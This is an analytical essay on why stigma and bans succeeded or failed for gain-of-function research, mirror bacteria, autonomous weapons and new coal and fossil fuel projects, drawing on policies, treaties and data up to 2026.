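The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. Some people think scientists altered the virus, while others think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the virus's origin, mostly with low confidence. In 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory accident without data that China had not shared. Even an accident wouldn't prove that the research was gain-of-function, since a scientist can catch an unaltered virus from a bat.

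Politicians ended up arguing about the definition. In 2021 Anthony Fauci, the head of NIH's infectious disease institute, told the Senate that NIH had not funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying. Later that year NIH disclosed that mice in one of the Wuhan experiments had become sicker with an altered bat virus than with the original. NIH maintained that this did not meet the 2017 definition, because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people. In 2024 Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told a House committee that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in the generic sense of the term.

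Fauci responded to the stigma much as the Austrian government had in 2000. He denied that the label "gain-of-function" applied, rather than defending reckless experiments. The label had at least two reasonable meanings, so his critics could call the denial a lie while his supporters called it accurate.

The dispute did not follow party lines before the pandemic. Barack Obama's administration began the funding pause and Donald Trump's ended it. After 2020, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the virus came from a laboratory, and Republican politicians took up the campaign against gain-of-function research. Florida banned research that enhances potential pandemic pathogens in 2023.

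Partisanship probably made the stigma stronger in some circles and weaker in others. It gave the critics powerful allies in government who could withhold grants without researchers' agreement but couldn't make them ashamed of the work. For many scientists, agreeing that the research was too dangerous now looked like siding with people who blamed their colleagues for millions of deaths.

### A ban based on outcomes

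Joe Biden's administration published a broader review policy in 2024. According to Reason, the policy still let funding agencies decide which experiments needed extra scrutiny, and the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. In May 2025, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH then ended support for such work in certain foreign countries and suspended it everywhere else, according to a notice reproduced by the University of Maine.

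Trump's order called for a replacement policy within 120 days, but the White House took almost 15 months. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition. Such research remains legal when privately funded, though the government wants to find ways to control that too.

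The definition had changed at almost every stage:

| Rule | Pathogens covered | What brought research under the rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pause, January 2012 | H5N1 bird flu | Making it more transmissible | Voluntary halt |
| US policy, March 2012 | 15 named pathogens and toxins | Any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility | Extra review |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Likely to become more dangerous or transmissible in mammals | No new federal money |
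| Review framework, 2017 | Potential pandemic pathogens | Likely to create or use an enhanced version | Extra review |
| US policy, 2024 | A longer list, plus others with pandemic potential | A list of outcomes, or a greater threat of a pandemic | Extra review |
| Executive order, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Any of seven outcomes, with significant consequences for society | Funding ended or suspended |
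| US policy, 2026 | Any biological agent | Any of seven outcomes, with significant negative consequences for society | Federal funding banned |

The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy are nearly the same as those in the March 2012 policy. The important changes were that the government dropped the list of pathogens and replaced review with a ban. The rules now depend on what the research might lead to (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). The government had a good reason to drop the list, which included no coronaviruses. But anyone could check whether a pathogen was on it, while experts can disagree about whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

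Researchers have to judge whether the policy covers an experiment before they know the result. It covers experiments that seek or achieve a forbidden outcome, or that carry a substantial risk of one. A virologist can therefore do forbidden research by accident, whereas someone who fires a nuclear weapon knows it at the time. A scientist who gets a dangerous result unexpectedly must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such a result can lose federal funding for up to five years.

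The ban is also less absolute than the policy's opening paragraph suggests. That paragraph describes research that people should not do "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition requires officials to weigh any contribution to new medicines against the possible harm, a comparison that a taboo would rule out.

Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects suspended since 2025 would stay suspended for the time being. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research stopped too. Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter rules for years, told the same outlet that the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy's purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. Agencies had until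 mid-November 2026 to explain how they would apply the policy.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports similar concerns among infectious disease and biosafety experts. The ban's vague wording strengthens these objections because its opponents can defend tuberculosis research instead of the experiments that critics of gain-of-function research fear most.

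### A warning about something nobody had made

Scientists took a different approach to mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things almost always use only one. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and most experts think it would take at least a decade.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop mirror bacteria, which could then spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. They had been sceptical at first, and admitted that their analysis was uncertain. They wrote that unless compelling evidence showed that mirror organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous, nobody should create them, even with built-in safeguards,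 and funders should not pay for research with that goal. They proposed no new restrictions on most work with individual mirror molecules, which could become long-lasting drugs.

In the gain-of-function dispute, many of the best-known critics were epidemiologists and biosecurity experts, so virologists could see them as outsiders. With mirror life, some of the scientists calling for restraint were giving up their own plans. Kate Adamala had previously worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Another signatory, writing in Undark's *Reflecting on the Risks of ‘Mirror Life’* (2025), had spent decades interested in mirror molecules as drugs.

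Nearly 100 more researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025. Two of the original signatories wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. In March 2026 a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* series called for clear "red lines" to be set well before mirror life became feasible. The US policy of July 2026 included mirror life in its funding ban with a six-word footnote, "This includes creation of mirror organisms," but took pages to define dangerous gain-of-function research.

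Some experts question the threat from mirror bacteria. In BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, said that the evidence for immune evasion was weak and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror bacteria. One expert told Cara, in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026), that he did not take the threat seriously at all because nobody had come close to making such an organism. At a 2025 workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), one participant pointed out that significant evidence for judging the threat was missing. These objections are mostly about how dangerous mirror bacteria would be, and few people argue that the world needs them.

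### Is a product easier to stigmatize than a method?

Sebastian Oehm, one of the 38 scientists, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, whereas "mirror bacteria are not very useful, but very dangerous". This distinction helps explain why the debate has been easier than others, since people can condemn the bacteria without condemning the chemistry. Useful and dangerous gain-of-function methods are harder to separate, because a technique that helps one researcher test a vaccine could help another make a virus more transmissible.

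The comparison doesn't prove that naming a product reduced resistance to the call for restraint. Mirror bacteria also had few defenders, no political party had adopted the cause, and hardly anyone's career depended on making them. If they had seemed likely to lead to a cure for cancer, the call would have met much more resistance, however clearly the scientists named what they opposed.

Gene editing is a cleaner test because the condemned act and the accepted research used the same method. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him within days, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. CRISPR, the method he used, stayed respectable, and two of its inventors won a Nobel Prize in 2020. But the twins were identifiable children whom he had put at risk,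 so the visible-victims explanation fits this case as well.

A clear name is not enough to create a stigma, though. In 2005 American government scientists announced that they had rebuilt the virus behind the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Few products are more alarming or easier to name. Some critics were appalled, but *Science* published the work with the approval of the government's biosecurity advisers, who thought the knowledge was worth having. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for reconstructing extinct pathogens. The virus was as easy to name in 2005 as it is now, so a clear name can't explain why the government changed its position.

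Most plausibly, naming a product makes agreement easier when people already see little use for it, which is not the case with superintelligence.

Even opponents of mirror life have to consider methods when they ask how to prevent it. Oehm warned against drawing a line just before the final bad outcome, because crossing it even slightly would put the world at risk. Adamala and colleagues therefore also want to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. Some scientists would stop earlier, at a mirror version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist who had called the alarm over mirror life premature, suggested at the 2025 workshop that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

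But a mirror ribosome could also make useful mirror molecules more cheaply. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a living organism or synthetic cell. As a first step, he proposes a global moratorium on research explicitly intended to bring mirror cells closer. The moratorium would not cover a scientist who built the same ribosome to make drugs.

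## Why is there still no ban on autonomous weapons?

Since 2013 an international campaign has tried to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, 128 governments agreed only to spend two more years drafting a document that may not be binding, although most of them had wanted to negotiate a treaty.

Considered alone, the lack of a ban is another failure that fits every explanation, because autonomous weapons are hard to define, powerful countries want them, and the Geneva forum decides by consensus. Comparing it with two earlier bans makes the explanations easier to tell apart. Governments in the same forum banned blinding lasers in 1995, and a treaty against landmines followed outside it two years later.

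### Which weapons are autonomous?

Weapons have long gone off without a human decision. A soldier who lays a landmine doesn't know who will step on it. Many warships carry guns that detect incoming missiles by radar and shoot at them automatically, because sailors would react too slowly. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives onto the source. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, count the Harpy as fully autonomous and point out that last-ditch defensive systems operated without AI for decades.

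Newer drones automate more of the attack. With terminal guidance, a pilot picks a target on a screen and software steers the drone for the last stretch, so it can still hit the target if jamming cuts the radio link. With AI target selection, the software finds the target too.

| Weapon | What people choose | What the weapon does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Where to lay it | Explodes under whoever steps on it |
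| Ship defence gun | When to switch it on | Detects and shoots at incoming missiles |
| Harpy | The area and the kind of radar | Finds a radar and dives onto it |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The particular target | Steers the last stretch |
| Drone with AI target selection | The area and the kinds of target | Finds a target and attacks it |

Some newer weapons give people more control than older ones do. A drone with terminal guidance attacks only the target its pilot picked, whereas someone who lays a landmine can't choose its victim. The most advanced drones differ from the Harpy mainly in what they can recognize.

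Rosert and Sauer argue that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, rather than a category of weapon, and that its degree can vary from one task or moment to the next. The same drone might need a pilot's approval on one flight but not the next if someone changes a setting.

Any definition therefore includes some existing weapons and leaves out others. In 2018 China proposed a very narrow one that required, among other things, that the weapon be impossible to stop once started and able to learn from its surroundings in ways people did not expect. Nothing in the table meets that definition. A much broader definition, which the campaign and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted from American military doctrine, covers any weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention. That includes the Harpy and the ship guns, and arguably mines,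 though the Pentagon's own rules exclude mines.

The Geneva negotiators ended up close to the American version. Their December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. In a United Nations transcript from 4 September 2026, the chair of the talks explains that the description is based on what a system can do, and that the negotiators had rejected proposals based on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a ship gun with an automatic mode would count even if its main purpose were something else. The description covers a weapon that people send to look for anything of a certain type, but not an attack on a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation.

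A ban based on the narrow definition would not require anyone to give up a weapon, because nobody has one that fits it. The broad definition would also cover guns that protect sailors from missiles, and navies would refuse to give those up.

### How governments banned lasers and landmines

The Geneva forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty to which governments can add a protocol for each kind of weapon. Its ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for banning a weapon in advance. Rosert and Sauer call that ban preventive, though they note that some variants of these lasers had already appeared on battlefields.

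Lasers were also a dual-use technology. Armies used them to measure distances and guide bombs, and a beam that destroys a tank's sensors can also destroy the eyes of its crew. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain wanted to prohibit only weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, which would not cover accidental injuries. Their version prevailed, so armies could keep their rangefinders. The ban depended on what a weapon was designed to do, and the negotiators on autonomous weapons rejected that kind of test in 2026.

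Some officials had argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing one. The ICRC responded quietly by holding four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the medical, legal and technical questions. Everyone could imagine going blind, and doctors explained that these injuries would be permanent. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for it.

Landmines were a harder target because armies everywhere already used them. Soldiers had called them cowardly in the nineteenth century and then grudgingly accepted them, much as they later did with gas. Campaigners collected figures from field hospitals and showed photographs of people who had lost limbs. They also publicized studies that questioned whether mines much affected the outcome of wars.

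Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines first tried the Geneva forum. It produced rules that distinguished between "dumb" and "smart" mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. In those talks, a two-thirds majority could decide, and only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights. They finished the treaty in 14 months. By 2020, according to Rosert and Sauer, it had almost ended the production, trade and use of these mines. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia, so even an established norm can weaken when governments start to see a weapon as useful again.

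### Why the old campaign was hard to repeat

The campaign against autonomous weapons hired veterans of the landmine campaign and followed a similar plan. By May 2020 it had 160 member organizations in 66 countries. Rosert and Sauer thought the plan was unlikely to work. One of them belongs to a scientists' group that helped start the opposition to these weapons.

The main reason, according to Rosert and Sauer, is that stigma needs a clear division between good and bad, and autonomy doesn't provide one. "Mines maim civilians" is a simple message about an object anyone can recognize. An autonomous drone may look exactly like one that a pilot controls, and it leaves no characteristic wound because it carries ordinary bombs. When they were writing, there were also no photographs of victims and no data on a global crisis.

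The name "killer robots" attracted attention, but it also made the weapons sound like science fiction, which let opponents of a ban call the discussion premature. An early attempt to ban blinding lasers failed in the 1970s partly because the lasers seemed futuristic compared with napalm.

Campaigners also relied on the argument that autonomous weapons would be illegal because they would not be able to tell civilians from soldiers. That argument could fail if the software improves, because an autonomous weapon may then distinguish between them as well as a tired pilot does.

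Rosert and Sauer would base the case for a ban on dignity instead. They argue that letting a machine decide who dies treats people as objects, however accurate the machine is. But landmines also kill without anyone weighing the victim's life, and a general who shells a town from 20 kilometres away may know nothing about the people there. Anyone who finds autonomous weapons uniquely degrading has to explain how they differ from landmines and long-range shelling.

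The comparison has a weakness, since both earlier campaigns succeeded. Without a failed campaign to compare them with, it is hard to know which of their features mattered. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they can't rank the factors or say which combinations are enough for a campaign to succeed.

### Requiring human control instead

Their second proposal is that governments accept a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever weapon they use, instead of trying to ban a category of weapons. The army that launched a drone would then have to show that somebody was properly in control of the attack, whereas a ban requires an accuser to show that the drone belongs to the forbidden class. The duty would also cover weapons not yet invented, as the general purpose criterion does for poisons.

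Control is also a matter of degree. An officer who checks for civilians and then sends a drone to destroy any tank within two square kilometres during the next twenty minutes has a good deal of control, while one who releases it over a city for a week has hardly any. Many cases fall in between, and a person who approves a computer's suggestion every few seconds may have only nominal control. Negotiators could make the duty easier to check by limiting the area, the duration and the kinds of target, but any number they chose would be open to Schelling's question of why ten and not eleven.

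The idea has nonetheless gained support in Geneva. A November 2024 draft described in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* would have prohibited autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The text that governments agreed on in September 2026 also requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law.

The states could agree on the wording partly because they had not settled what it meant. At a meeting the following week, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey had already said on the record that the phrase did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

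### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, called on members of the weapons convention to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The nonbinding resolution passed by a large margin, although Russia and the United States opposed it.

Drafting officially ended on 4 September 2026. The delegates stopped the clock that evening, and AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they reached agreement the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed a requirement that the weapons be predictable and reliable, a reference to ethics, and a rule that people must review military targets identified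 by AI before an attack. Belgium had warned against such a "consensus spree" of deletions in March, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization.

The agreed text still describes the weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and lists ways to reduce risks and keep people accountable. Austria said the text was well below what it had hoped for, but wanted to use it as the basis for a treaty.

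The Review Conference in November was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating a ban. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter article from an advocacy group that favours a treaty, describes how the proposed wording changed over the final days. Most governments initially backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon the plan was for a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. Later versions proposed a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three.

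The result was a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide afterwards whether the instrument should be binding. Opponents of the treaty had worked against it more or less bit by bit. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Brazil, Ireland and others conceded because they feared leaving with no agreement at all.

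### Who wanted what

Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It said that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful.

The United States also thought existing law provided a framework, but it was more willing to discuss details. It praised the September text and asked for more time to work out how the law applied. In November it proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) quotes a senior diplomat as saying that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, and reports that Washington had formally approached at least six governments for support.

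China's position is less clear. At the September meeting it welcomed the agreed text, supported developing rules for new technologies, and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. It did not say whether the rules should be binding. In 2018, some observers took its signals as support for banning the use of autonomous weapons but not their development.

India told the same meeting that "stigmatization of emerging technologies should be avoided". Governments seldom acknowledge so openly that stigma could harm their interests. India and Turkey preferred guidelines to a treaty. EU diplomats also named Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea among those resisting binding rules. France wanted a partly binding document, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol.

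On the other side, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding protocol. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the campaign's count of 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Some of the states that were only open to it may not have been willing to push for one, but a majority vote would very probably have favored negotiations.

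### Weapons without a first use

Armies kept adding autonomy to their weapons while diplomats discussed definitions. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, had hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel didn't establish whether the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. A machine may therefore have chosen and killed a person for the first time on a date nobody can identify, whereas the date of the first atomic bombing is known.

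Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that autonomous weapons have now reached the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more cautious, citing activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances but are not yet widespread. Each step towards autonomy has an obvious military reason. A drone that can finish its attack alone remains useful when the enemy jams its radio link, and letting it look for the target too is then a fairly small addition.

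Governments are open about their autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference. A government accused of a gas attack would deny it, so one that advertises its autonomous weapons evidently expects little stigma. This suggests that the weapons are well on their way to becoming normal among the countries that build them.

Elsewhere the objections have grown. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 members of the convention in favour of a ban in early 2020, and by August 2026 the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. These figures don't measure the same thing, because an instrument could ban some weapons and regulate others. Still, six years of increasing use haven't made most governments indifferent. Countries with large drone programmes may also have accepted the weapons because they wanted them, and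 would have done so without any gradual process.

### What stopped a treaty?

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a clear category? | Yes, weapons designed to blind | Yes | No, a function of many weapons |
| Could people picture the injury? | Yes | Yes, from photographs | No characteristic injury |
| Did great powers want to keep them? | Not strongly | Yes | Yes |
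| How did governments decide? | By consensus | By vote if necessary, in a separate process | By consensus |
| Outcome | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia and China | Two more years of drafting |

The consensus rule best explains what happened on the night of 20 November, because it let Russia keep the word "negotiate" out of the mandate without needing any other country's support. But the ban on blinding lasers passed in the same forum under the same rule, so consensus stops a ban only when some government cares enough to block it. Russia and the United States saw enough military value in autonomous weapons to use their veto, because they expect to fight with them.

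The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons explains less of the outcome than the discreteness hypothesis suggests. In September all 128 governments accepted a description of the weapons, which the American delegate called flexible and clear. Two months later the governments could not agree to negotiate. If vagueness had been the main obstacle, removing some of it should have helped more. But the description was easy to accept because it had no legal force, and Turkey accepted it on the understanding that it was only descriptive. A definition that required navies to scrap certain guns would have met much more opposition.

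The deletions in September are more telling. The United States and Russia removed a rule that a person must review every target identified by AI, and kept the vaguer promise of "control and human judgment". The rule was fairly specific, and an army could tell whether its own officers were following it. The two governments seem to have objected to it because it was clear. Governments also did not adopt a usable line proposed by the ICRC (2026), which would have prohibited autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly but allowed guns that shoot at missiles.

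The difficulty of defining autonomous weapons probably mattered more in the earlier years. Governments began discussing them in 2014 and took twelve years to agree on a description. In the meantime, the weapons went from prototypes to battlefields, and the countries that had them gained more reason to keep them. The weapons also had no recognizable form or injury associated with them, which made it harder to rouse the public anger that had moved governments to act on landmines.

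If the forum had decided by majority, governments would probably now be negotiating a treaty, but Russia and the United States would probably refuse to join. If the weapons had been nearly useless, consensus would have been much easier to reach, even with an imprecise definition. By this comparison, military value is the most important of the three explanations for why the leading military powers remain unrestrained.

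The majority can still get around the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, a majority of members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, though the conference might not agree on one. They could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as the opponents of landmines did, but some governments that want a treaty are reluctant to do this. South Africa, which asked for a negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks out of the one forum that includes the major military powers.

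A treaty that those powers did not join might still influence them, since the landmine treaty led even some countries outside it to change their behaviour. But the use of autonomous weapons can be harder to detect than the use of landmines, because a newly laid mine is evidence that somebody has used one, while the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person chose its target.

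## Has a norm against new coal and other fossil fuel projects taken hold?

Burning coal, oil and gas is very hard to stigmatize because nearly everyone depends on it, it does a great deal of good, and the damage to the climate builds up over decades from billions of small acts. Some campaigners have therefore shifted from trying to stigmatize emissions in general to trying to stop the construction of new coal plants, oil fields and pipelines.

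A norm against new coal projects has partly taken hold. The number of countries planning or building coal plants has fallen by more than half since 2014, but China and India, which build nearly all the new ones, show little sign of shame about doing so. The norm is much weaker for oil and gas.

### Why a coal mine is easier to condemn than a tonne of carbon dioxide

The political scientist Fergus Green argued for this change of target in 2018. Climate treaties ask governments to limit average warming, which few people can picture, but everyone knows what a coal mine is, and "no new coal mines" is a simple slogan. Mines and power plants also harm people nearby, through dirty air or lost farmland, while the victims of climate change may live on another continent or not have been born yet. People living near a mine or plant can identify the cause of these local harms without a climate model.

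Campaigners can also blame specific people and institutions for a project. Climate change as a whole looks structural, in Keck and Sikkink's sense, because everyone who drives a car or heats a home contributes to it. But a pipeline has an owner, a bank that lent the money and a minister who signed the permit. The American campaigner Bill McKibben, who helped start the movement to make universities and pension funds sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, wrote in 2012 that movements need enemies and named the fossil fuel industry as his.

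Sikkink (2023), in *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics*, finds Green's proposal persuasive and suggests that norms against coal may already be starting to cascade. She adds that campaigns do better against morally or materially vulnerable targets, and that fossil fuel companies, the United States, China and India have not proved vulnerable so far. She notes that some climate experts dismiss campaigns against particular fuels as a distraction from carbon pricing.

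One weakness of Green's argument is that local harm and climate harm don't always go together. A coal plant in a desert warms the planet as much as one in a city, but few people live nearby to protest. Gas plants produce much less soot than coal plants, so dirty air is a weaker argument against them.

### The "No New Fossil" proposal

Green, Bois von Kursk and Pye (2024), in *No new fossil fuel projects*, turned the idea into a rule under which governments would stop permitting new exploration, new extraction sites and large new infrastructure that burns fossil fuels, including expansions of existing projects. Existing projects could continue for the time being.

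Their first premise is that the world already has enough fossil fuel projects. They compared existing projects with 26 scenarios in which warming stays at about 1.5°C, leaving out those that rely heavily on removing carbon dioxide from the air. Oil and gas fields already in production or under development could meet demand in these scenarios, and the world had far more coal plants than it needed. Existing gas power stations were also enough in most scenarios, with small shortfalls in India and sub-Saharan Africa.

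The scenarios assume that demand for fossil fuels falls fast enough to meet the 1.5°C target. Green and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that arguments for new projects assume governments will miss their goals. Many energy ministers probably do assume that. If they are right, a ban could cause shortages unless cleaner energy filled the gap. The scenarios show that new projects contradict governments' promises, which is useful for shaming them. They do not show that the world could manage without new projects on its present course.

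The second premise is that preventing a project is easier than closing one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new coal plant has to earn $70 for each megawatt-hour of electricity, $40 for fuel and staff and $30 to repay the cost of construction. If electricity sells for $55, nobody will build the plant. But an owner who has already built it will keep running it, because each megawatt-hour brings in $15 more than the fuel and staff cost. To close the plant, a government would have to tax it by more than $15 per megawatt-hour, or order it to shut and perhaps face a claim for compensation. Foreign investors can often bring such claims before private tribunals. Unions also fight harder for jobs their members already have than for jobs a future plant might create.

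Europe is planning little new coal capacity but has been slow to close existing plants. Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* reports that the European Union and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, account for less than 1% of the coal capacity planned worldwide. Yet 69% of the coal units due to close in the EU in 2025 stayed open, mostly because of delays that began during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023.

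The third premise is that outsiders can check whether governments comply. Permits usually involve a public process, and nobody can hide the construction of a power station for long. A leader who promises to stop issuing permits can also break that promise within weeks, whereas one who promises to eliminate emissions by 2050 will have left office long before then. Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit, has shown that the checking is feasible by tracking every known coal unit of at least 30 megawatts, including proposed units.

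A norm against new fossil fuel projects gives people discrete events to notice. Coal burns day and night, but a permit is either granted or not, and it has a date and a signature. The norm also resembles the British abolitionists' decision to attack the slave trade before slavery. Existing plants would take a long time to disappear, however. American coal plants that closed in 2025 were 50 years old on average, so a plant that opened that year could still be burning coal in 2075 if it lasted as long.

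### Fewer countries, more coal plants

Global Energy Monitor's figures, including those in *Just 15 countries account for 98% of new coal-power development* (Hummer, Lim and colleagues, 2024), show both the norm's success and its limits. A large coal plant has a capacity, or maximum power output, of about one gigawatt (GW).

| Date | Countries planning or building coal plants | Capacity planned or under construction |
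|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75 | 1,576 GW |
| Mid-2024 | 40 | 604 GW |
| End of 2024 | 38 | 633 GW |
| End of 2025 | 32 | 710 GW |

The number of countries planning new coal plants kept falling after mid-2024, but the remaining ones planned more. Turkey had more than 70 proposed plants in 2015 and only one a decade later. Brazil and Honduras dropped their last proposals in 2025, which left none in Latin America. China proposed or revived a record 162 GW that year.

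The world added 97.4 GW of coal capacity in 2025, more than in any earlier year except 2015. China and India accounted for about 90% of it, and for 95% of the capacity still under construction. But coal plants generated 0.6% less electricity than in 2024 even though their total capacity grew by 3.5%, so output per unit of capacity fell by about 4%. Wind and solar met most or all of the growth in electricity demand in China and India.

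These figures show a problem with a norm against construction. A new plant that mostly stands idle does less harm than an old one that runs all day, but only the new one violates the norm. Supporters of the norm can reply that an idle plant is tempting to use. China already pays coal plants partly for being available, whether or not they generate power, which weakens their owners' reasons to close them.

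Coal expansion continued in the first half of 2026. Hummer (2026), in *New data insights*, still counts 32 countries planning or building coal plants. China opened more than 30 GW, about 85% of the world total, and companies there proposed another 69.3 GW. Many of those proposals may never be built, because Chinese officials permitted only 8.6 GW and a central government policy from April calls for reasonable control of coal capacity. In India, companies began building 21.6 GW in the same six months, as much as in the previous seven full years combined. Owners worldwide retired 4.9 GW, the lowest half-year figure since the data began in 2015.

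### Who joined the coal alliance

Canada and Britain launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance in 2017. Its government members promise to build no new coal power stations unless the plants capture and store their carbon dioxide. They also promise to phase out existing plants that don't, by 2030 in the OECD and the EU and by 2040 elsewhere. The alliance's *The global hub for coal to clean transitions* now lists 65 national governments, 52 regional and city governments, and 66 businesses, financial institutions and utilities as members.

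The Powering Past Coal Alliance's 65 member countries are about a third of the world's states, close to Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point, but the two states that matter most for coal, China and India, have not joined. Hoppe and Scheewel (2026) calculate in *Powering Past Coal Alliance* that members produce only 11% of the world's coal power. The countries that joined at the alliance's launch tended to have well-functioning governments and little coal to give up. Norway, a member, exports a great deal of oil and gas but hardly uses coal for electricity, so it had to change almost nothing to join.

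On average, members have reduced coal's share of their electricity faster than other countries, but many of them would probably have done so anyway. Hoppe and Scheewel cite a 2019 estimate that members' pledges to retire coal plants early would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, about two weeks of the world's energy emissions. They found that Germany's membership did not speed up its exit from coal. German politicians negotiated the exit at home and settled on 2038, eight years after the alliance's deadline.

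Morocco is better evidence that joining the alliance can affect a country's coal policy. When it joined in 2023, coal supplied over 60% of its electricity and it had no date for phasing coal out. Two years later it committed to ending coal power by 2040, and experts attribute that date directly to the alliance. South Korea, which has the world's seventh-largest coal fleet, joined in late 2025, the same year it opened its last planned coal plant.

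Membership doesn't reliably restrain a government that has changed its mind. Hoppe and Scheewel still list the United States as a member. In 2025 the US government used emergency orders to keep five coal plants open, and the country was the only major economy where coal generation rose.

### Lending abroad and building at home

Foreign lenders have retreated from coal faster than builders have. According to CREA (2025), a research centre on energy and air pollution, China was the world's largest public financier of coal until 2021, when President Xi Jinping promised that it would build no new coal plants abroad. Nesan, Qiu and Wang (2025), in *Four years on*, count 59.3 GW of overseas projects cancelled since then. The remaining pipeline shrank from 49.5 GW in 2024 to 31.4 GW in July 2025.

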